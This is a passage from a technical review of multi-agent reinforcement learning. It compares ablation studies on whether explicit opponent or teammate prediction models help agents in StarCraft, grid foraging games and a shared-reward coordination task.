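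An agent without an explicit opponent model may still learn about its opponents. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* calls this implicit modelling, where the agent's policy or value estimates contain information about the others that never takes the form of a prediction. *Understanding the World to Solve Social Dilemmas using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop abstract, reports that agents' world models came to encode what the other agents were doing, although the check was only qualitative. An ablation that removes an explicit predictor therefore measures what the predictor adds to whatever the rest of the network has learned about the other agents.

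Davies and colleagues used a more informative design to test LeMOL, which learns how its opponent learns. Besides the versions described earlier, which ignored the opponent's learning or had an untrained opponent model, they tested one whose opponent model was always right. Results with the perfect model show the most that better prediction could achieve. The untrained model keeps the network's size and inputs the same but removes the information a trained model would supply. The agent improved more when its opponent model was more accurate, especially when it had no access to the opponent's policy.

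Another control is to train the predictor on wrong answers. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) does this with language-model agents that learn to predict the next observation in text-based environments. On a set of household tasks, training on mismatched next observations instead of the true ones lowered prediction accuracy by 29.8%, but the share of tasks solved at the first attempt fell by only 2.75 points. Any benefit from the extra training on these tasks therefore hardly depended on correct predictions. Researchers could test a teammate predictor the same way by training it on actions from a different match.

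It also matters which errors the experiment counts. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) builds families of forward models with the same total error, distributed differently between the parts of the state that affect a decision and the parts that don't. Planning success was only weakly associated with total error but closely associated with error on the relevant parts. At the doorway, the learner needs to know whether the other robot will yield. An opponent model that predicts only this correctly would have a poor average score but still be adequate for the learner's decision.

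Finally, results vary between runs. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) recommends reporting a 95% confidence interval for every task, averaging the middle half of the results across tasks, and publishing the raw data. Few of the experiments below meet that standard, and most use three to six random seeds.

### MATWM and its teammate predictor

Deihim and colleagues ablated the opponent model in MATWM, a model-based system. At every simulated step, a Transformer estimates the probability of each teammate's possible actions from the history of the agent's own compressed observations. The policy and the value estimate take these probabilities as extra inputs, but the forward model, which is conditioned on the agent's own action, does not.

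The main test covered 12 StarCraft maps, nine easy ones with 50,000 real environment steps and three hard ones with 200,000. Averaged over the maps, MATWM won 61.1% of its battles, MARIE 57.1% and MAMBA 45.4%. The best model-free method, QPLEX, won 24.3%. MATWM was ahead of MARIE on nine maps, but on the three hard ones MARIE averaged 40% and MATWM 39%. Each figure is a median of four seeds, and the standard deviation was above 20 points on several maps, so MATWM's four-point lead over MARIE is small by comparison.

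The lead is also weak evidence about the effect of teammate prediction, because the systems differ in many other ways. MATWM compresses observations differently from MARIE, updates its networks after every real step, and favours recent data. The ablations are more useful, and the table shows them beside the best model-free score that Deihim and colleagues report for the same task and budget. The first three rows are win rates in StarCraft, and the others are rewards on each game's own scale.

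| Task | Best model-free | Full MATWM | No teammate predictor | Uniform replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 61 | 83 | 65 | 74 |
| 8m | 60 | 65 | 0 | 52 |
| so_many_baneling | 52 | 74 | 0 | 59 |
| Cooperative Pong | 11.7 | 54.5 | 56.3 | 52.1 |
| Pistonball | 8.4 | 92.6 | 90.3 | 85.1 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 9.2 | 146.8 | 130.0 | 133.5 |
| Pure Coordination | 0.0 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 6.0 |

Deihim and colleagues conclude that modelling teammates helps most where many agents have to coordinate closely. They suggest the predictor did not help in Cooperative Pong because each player mainly has to track the ball. The two zeros are the most striking results and the hardest to interpret.

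At the end of training, MATWM without its teammate predictor did far worse on 8m than QMIX, a model-free method that also lacks a teammate predictor and won 60% of battles with the same 50,000 steps. Agents can evidently learn to win this battle without forecasting their teammates' moves, so the ablated version's zero win rate probably reflects training that failed or had not yet begun to produce wins. Deihim and colleagues note that MATWM often takes longer than other world models to find a winning strategy and then improves rapidly, so a modest delay can look like total failure at a fixed cutoff. Learning curves for the ablated version over, say, 200,000 steps would show whether the predictor makes success possible or only makes it come sooner.

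The full system's scores also differ between the two sets of results. On so_many_baneling, it won 86% in the main comparison and 74% in the ablation table. This 12-point gap is small compared with a fall to zero, but it is about as large as several of the other differences in the ablation table.

The number of agents alone doesn't explain the pattern. Pistonball has 20 agents, more than any of the StarCraft teams, but the predictor added only 2.3 points there. In the four games outside StarCraft, MATWM without its predictor still scored far above every model-free method. Nearly all of its advantage in those games therefore came from the rest of the system, mainly from training in a learned simulator.

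The ablation can't show that a model of others makes the forward model more accurate. The predictor's output never enters the forward model, and Deihim and colleagues block its training signal from reaching the encoder that compresses the observations, reasoning that the actions of half-trained teammates are too noisy to learn from. The predictor also uses only the learner's own history, so during play it gives the policy no information that the agent lacked. But it does learn from the teammates' recorded actions during training, and it may present what it has learned in a form that the policy can use more easily. Tacchetti and colleagues saw the same kind of benefit when they drew their forecasts onto the agent's view of the game.

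The replay ablation bears more directly on the forward model, which should go out of date more easily under uniform sampling. Scores fell most where agents took longest to find a winning strategy. On 8m, the win rate fell from 65% to 52%. This fits the theory, but the teammate predictor learns from the same batches as the forward model, so uniform sampling makes its forecasts more out of date too. Deihim and colleagues do not report prediction error, which would have shown which of the two got worse.

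Nobody has yet run the more direct test of comparing MATWM's design with one that feeds the predicted teammate actions into the forward model. *Dreaming Of Others* proposes such a forward model but reports no results.

### StarCraft without a teammate predictor

Other systems win the same battles without a teammate predictor. *MA-JEPA* (Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) starts from a weakness of models that condition only on an agent's own action. In StarCraft, whether an enemy survives the next step depends on how many agents on the team attack it. If killing an enemy takes three hits, an agent that fires at it will sometimes see it die and sometimes not, and can't predict which from its own action alone.

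During training, their system therefore uses a joint-action model that predicts a compressed version of each agent's next observation from the compressed states and actions of the whole team. Each agent combines that prediction with its own memory, as it would a real observation, so the policy never depends on information it would lack in battle. As in NashDreamer, the rollouts use the agents' actual current policies, so they need no opponent model.

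With 100,000 steps, this system won 92% of battles on 8m and 95% on so_many_baneling, the two maps where MATWM without its predictor won none. MATWM had only 50,000 steps, so these results can't rank the two systems, but they show that a team can win most battles on these maps without predicting its teammates' actions. On four of eight maps, the system's average matched or beat that of the best rival. Its closest rival was DMAWM, another 2026 world model for teams, which did much better on one map that requires repeated hit-and-run attacks (95.7% against 74.0%).

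Kaplowitz and colleagues kept the joint predictor in all their ablations and changed only which training signals reached the agents' local networks. Average win rates on three maps ranged from 69.8% to 77.0%, with three seeds per version. These ablations therefore do not measure how much the joint actions contribute.

### Learners that ignore one another

Doubts about explicit opponent models date back to their first use with deep networks. In He and colleagues' own tests of DRON, predicting the opponent's actions added little, and they concluded that explicit modelling brought limited improvement.

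Stronger opposing evidence came from StarCraft. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) compared teams trained with independent PPO to teams trained with MAPPO. In independent PPO, each agent estimates value from only its own observations and treats its teammates as part of the environment. MAPPO is a version of PPO whose value estimate has access to the full state of the battle during training. The table shows median win rates after 10 million steps. The MAPPO figures come from that method's developers.

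| Map | Independent PPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80% | 0% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60% | 9% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90% | 80% |
| 3m | 100% | 100% |
| 2m_vs_1z | 100% | 100% |

When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues gave their agents a value estimate based on the full state, the agents performed substantially worse on a selection of hard maps. More information can hurt performance if much of it is irrelevant and the network has to learn to ignore it.

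Their explanation for the success of independent PPO is that it limits how fast each agent's policy changes. PPO compares the new probability of an action with the old one and stops rewarding changes once the ratio leaves a set range, here 0.8 to 1.2. If every ratio stays in that range, the total variation distance between the old and new policies is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_a \pi^{\text{old}}(a \mid s) \times 0.2 = 0.1.$$

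By the bound for outdated own-action models, one teammate's update shifts the learner's apparent environment by at most 0.1 if the update stays within the clipping range. Clipping doesn't guarantee this, because it only removes the incentive to go further. When four teammates change together, the limit rises to $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 0.34.

The ablations support part of this account. Independent learning without clipping did poorly on all six maps tested, and lowering the learning rate didn't make up for the lack of clipping. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues did not measure how much each agent's environment changed, so the link to non-stationarity remains a hypothesis.

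These agents also share more than the label "independent" suggests. They all use the same policy network, so their policies are identical and change together. An agent that learns what it would do in a teammate's place has learned something about the teammate. Robots from different manufacturers wouldn't have this advantage.

Later work suggests that this result depends partly on the amount of experience. Independent PPO reached an 80% win rate on the corridor map after 10 million steps. After 400,000 steps on that map, all three model-free methods that Kaplowitz and colleagues tested had won nothing, while their own system had a 66% win rate. They didn't test independent PPO, and the StarCraft versions differ, but it seems safe to say that learners without a forward model can master these maps but need far more data.

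The StarCraft benchmark also limits what these experiments can show. *SMACv2* (2022) examines *open-loop* policies, which depend on the time step and don't react to what happens in the battle. When trained with MAPPO's method, they did as well as ordinary policies on several maps, including 2s3z, which is also used in the tests of MATWM and MA-JEPA. On others, such as 8m_vs_9m, they did much worse but still won often. If a team can win with open-loop policies, each agent can predict its teammates from the time step, and an opponent model can add almost nothing. StarCraft results are therefore weak evidence for or against opponent models. The models have little opportunity to help there, so the results can't show that they are unnecessary in general.

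*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) compares 16 training algorithms on games in which players' interests partly align and partly conflict. Independent learners consistently matched or beat centralised training in games that reward sustained reciprocity, but centralised training did better in games that reward coordination or the control of free-riding. The developers suggest that centralised training disrupts the gradual build-up of reciprocity. The comparison doesn't directly test opponent models, because centralised training uses everyone's observations to estimate value, not to forecast anyone's actions.

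### Predicting where a hidden rival is going

In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Marcel Petran and Stefan Edelkamp examine when an opponent model helps. Two agents compete for food on an 11×11 grid, where each can see only a few cells around it and walls block the view. One map has five pieces of food close together in the centre, and the other has seven scattered behind walls. The two sides are symmetric, so a player's fair share, which Petran and Edelkamp call the game value, is half the food (2.5 pieces on the dense map and 3.5 on the sparse one).

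The learner is a model-free variant of DQN. Its opponent model is a Transformer that reads up to 50 past observations and produces a heatmap of probabilities for the rival's next destination. The learner receives this heatmap as an extra image layer, aligned with the walls and the food. Petran and Edelkamp first trained the Transformer on games between simple scripted players. When they skipped this step, the early heatmaps were noise, and the learner began to ignore them and never recovered.

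They trained all the agents against a scripted opponent that heads for the nearest food it believes to be available, with three seeds per setting. Half of the settings used *one-step* updates, which calculate the value of a move from the next reward and the network's own estimate of what follows. The other half used *three-step* updates, which count three real rewards before relying on that estimate. With one-step updates, a distant reward takes longer to affect the values of earlier moves, which makes learning harder when rewards are rare.

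The agents differed most in reliability. With one-step updates, the agent without an opponent model had runs that failed or were very weak in three of the four settings. Its three runs ended between 37% and 46% of the game value on the sparse map with a long view, and between 47% and 68% on the dense map with a short view. The agent with an opponent model never finished below 80% on the dense map.

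With three-step updates, both agents trained successfully. On the sparse map, the agent with an opponent model reached 95% of the game value with a short view and 99.9% with a long view, while the agent without one reached 77–88%. On the dense map, both agents came close to the game value or slightly exceeded it, because losing one piece of food matters little when another is nearby.

Petran and Edelkamp then tested the trained agents against two other rivals, a forager that picks food at random and sticks with its choice, and a tracker that sees the whole map and races to the food nearest the learner. The table shows how much more food the agent with an opponent model collected on the sparse map after three-step training.

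| Rival | Short view | Long view |
|---|---|---|
| Training rival | +0.64 | +0.41 |
| Other forager | +0.31 | +0.52 |
| Tracker | +0.12 | +0.02 |

The advantage carried over to the other forager but almost disappeared against the tracker. Petran and Edelkamp explain that the learner doesn't know a forager's destination, whereas a tracker's destination depends on the learner's own position, which the learner can already see. The transfer to the other forager is less impressive because the opponent model's preliminary training had included that type of player, even though the learner had not met it. With a short view, the standard deviation was also as large as the advantage (+0.31).

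Petran and Edelkamp ran a "blindfold" test in which they replaced the heatmap with zeros in the trained agent. On the sparse map with a short view and three-step training, the agent's average against its training rival fell from 3.33 pieces of food to 2.23. This was 0.47 below the average of the agent trained without an opponent model, although both now had the same information, because the blindfolded agent had learned to rely on the heatmap, as the robots in *MAWAM* relied on their tokens. Petran and Edelkamp acknowledge that the drop reflects both the lost information and the unfamiliar input, so 1.10 overstates the heatmap's benefit. A fairer estimate is 0.64, the drop when the agent is retrained without the heatmap.

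Where ordinary training was unstable, agents often kept most of the benefit when they could no longer see the heatmap. On the dense map with a short view and one-step updates, hiding it reduced the advantage over the plain agent only from +0.57 to +0.53. The heatmap had improved learning, but the final policy hardly used it. Something similar could explain MATWM's results, where the teammate predictor may have helped mainly by getting training started.

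The plain agent has the same network and inputs as the agent with the opponent model, except for the heatmap. The heatmap summarises 50 past observations, and the plain agent has no comparable memory, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the opponent model from the effect of memory. Another result suggests that missing information explains part of the gap. When both agents also received a map of the estimated positions of the food and the rival, the heatmap agent's advantage on the sparse map shrank from +0.96 to +0.04 with a long view, and from +0.90 to +0.60 with a short one. A rough estimate of the rival's position can replace a forecast of its movement when the view is good, but does so less well when the rival is usually out of sight.

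### Using what the others actually did

The one-step task in *Look Back* compares predicting the other agents with using the outcome that their real choices produced.

Each of $K$ agents receives a private number $c_i$ between −10 and 10 and picks a number $a_i$ in the same range. Everyone then receives the same reward:

$$r = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} (c_i - a_i)^2.$$

Each agent should pick its own number, but it learns only from the shared total. Suppose there are eight agents and the learner, whose number is 4, picks 1. If the total cost is 509, the learner's mistake accounts for 9 and the other seven agents for 500. If the others pick at random, their contribution averages about 513 with a standard deviation of about 230, so the learner can't detect its 9 in any single round. With 60 agents, the standard deviation of the others' contribution is about 670.

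To judge an action, the learner compares a real round with three imagined ones in which it chooses again. An ordinary world model, or own-action model, receives only the learner's number and action, so it has to estimate the others' contribution anew each time. The counterfactual model also receives the real total cost. Given a total of 509 and the learner's own cost of 9, it can calculate that the others contributed 500 and that picking 4 would have given a total of 500. The others' contribution is the same in every imagined round, so it cancels out of the comparison.

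Kim, Abbasov and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same data, using networks slightly smaller than the agents' policy networks. The counterfactual models were easier to learn at every group size tested (8, 20 and 60 agents), and the policies that used them earned more reward over six trials. When all methods had the same number of real rounds during policy training, the counterfactual method had the highest return. The methods compared included COMA, an established multi-agent method that also estimates what would have happened if one agent had acted differently.

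The models greatly reduce the amount of real interaction needed. With $K$ agents, testing three real alternatives for every agent takes $1 + 3K$ rounds per update, or 181 with 60 agents, while an update takes only one round when a learned model supplies the alternatives. These counts exclude the data for training the models, which I estimate at about 440,000 rounds with 60 agents, or 4% of the 10 million used for learning.

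The type of data is a bigger obstacle, because the models learned from pairs of rounds in which one agent chose again while every other agent's number and choice stayed the same. Researchers can replay a round this way in a simulator but not in the real world. Kim and colleagues instead built a counterfactual model from ordinary records of a single-agent video game, but they haven't tried this with several agents.

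The test is also unusually favourable to the idea because the agents' contributions add up, so the others' actions don't change which action is best for the learner. At the doorway, by contrast, the value of going depends entirely on whether the other robot yields. Kim and colleagues prove that the advantage of a counterfactual comparison shrinks as such interactions grow. In a separate bandit task where chance acted only by changing the effects of actions, their learning signal was 3.45 times as variable as with independent simulations.

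### The comparisons side by side

Some experiments from earlier sections also belong in this comparison, though several removed something other than the opponent model. NashDreamer's card-game results compare learning with and without a forward model, and the agents in the ICCS study have no opponent model to remove. Yu and colleagues removed the higher levels of MBOM but kept the basic prediction of the opponent's actions, and that prediction was enough against opponents that didn't learn.

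The table lists the experiments that changed what an agent knows or predicts about the other agents. Of these, only Davies and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (AORPO) and Kim and colleagues (*Look Back*) measured both prediction and performance.

| Study | Information available | What the researchers removed | Effect on prediction error | Effect on return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davies and colleagues (LeMOL) | Opponent's actions | Modelling of the opponent's learning | Higher and less steady | Lower |
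| Zhang and colleagues (AORPO) | Others' actions and answers to queries | Queries, leaving opponent models to run throughout | Higher over a rollout | Lower in cooperative navigation |
| Holeček and Lisý (Rock-Paper-Scissors) | Both players' moves | Opponent's move as an input to the forward model | Reward error rose to about 1.0 instead of falling to zero | No test of play |
| Deihim and colleagues (MATWM) | Own observations; teammates' actions as training targets | Teammate predictor | No figures | Lower in six of seven tasks, zero in two |
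| Deihim and colleagues (MATWM) | Same | Preference for recent data | No figures | Lower in all seven tasks |
| Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | Own observations; full state in training | Full state as an input to the value estimate | No predictions to score | Equal or higher on the five maps shown |
| Petran and Edelkamp | Own partial view; the opponent model also has past views | Opponent model, by retraining | Baseline makes no forecasts | Lower by 0.4 to 1.5 on the sparse map against the training rival; little change on the dense map once training was stable |
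| Petran and Edelkamp | Same | Heatmap, after training | No forecasts left to score | Lower by up to 1.1 on average; almost no change on the dense map with a short view |
| Kim and colleagues (*Look Back*) | Own number and action; shared reward | Real outcome as an input to the model | Higher | Lower |
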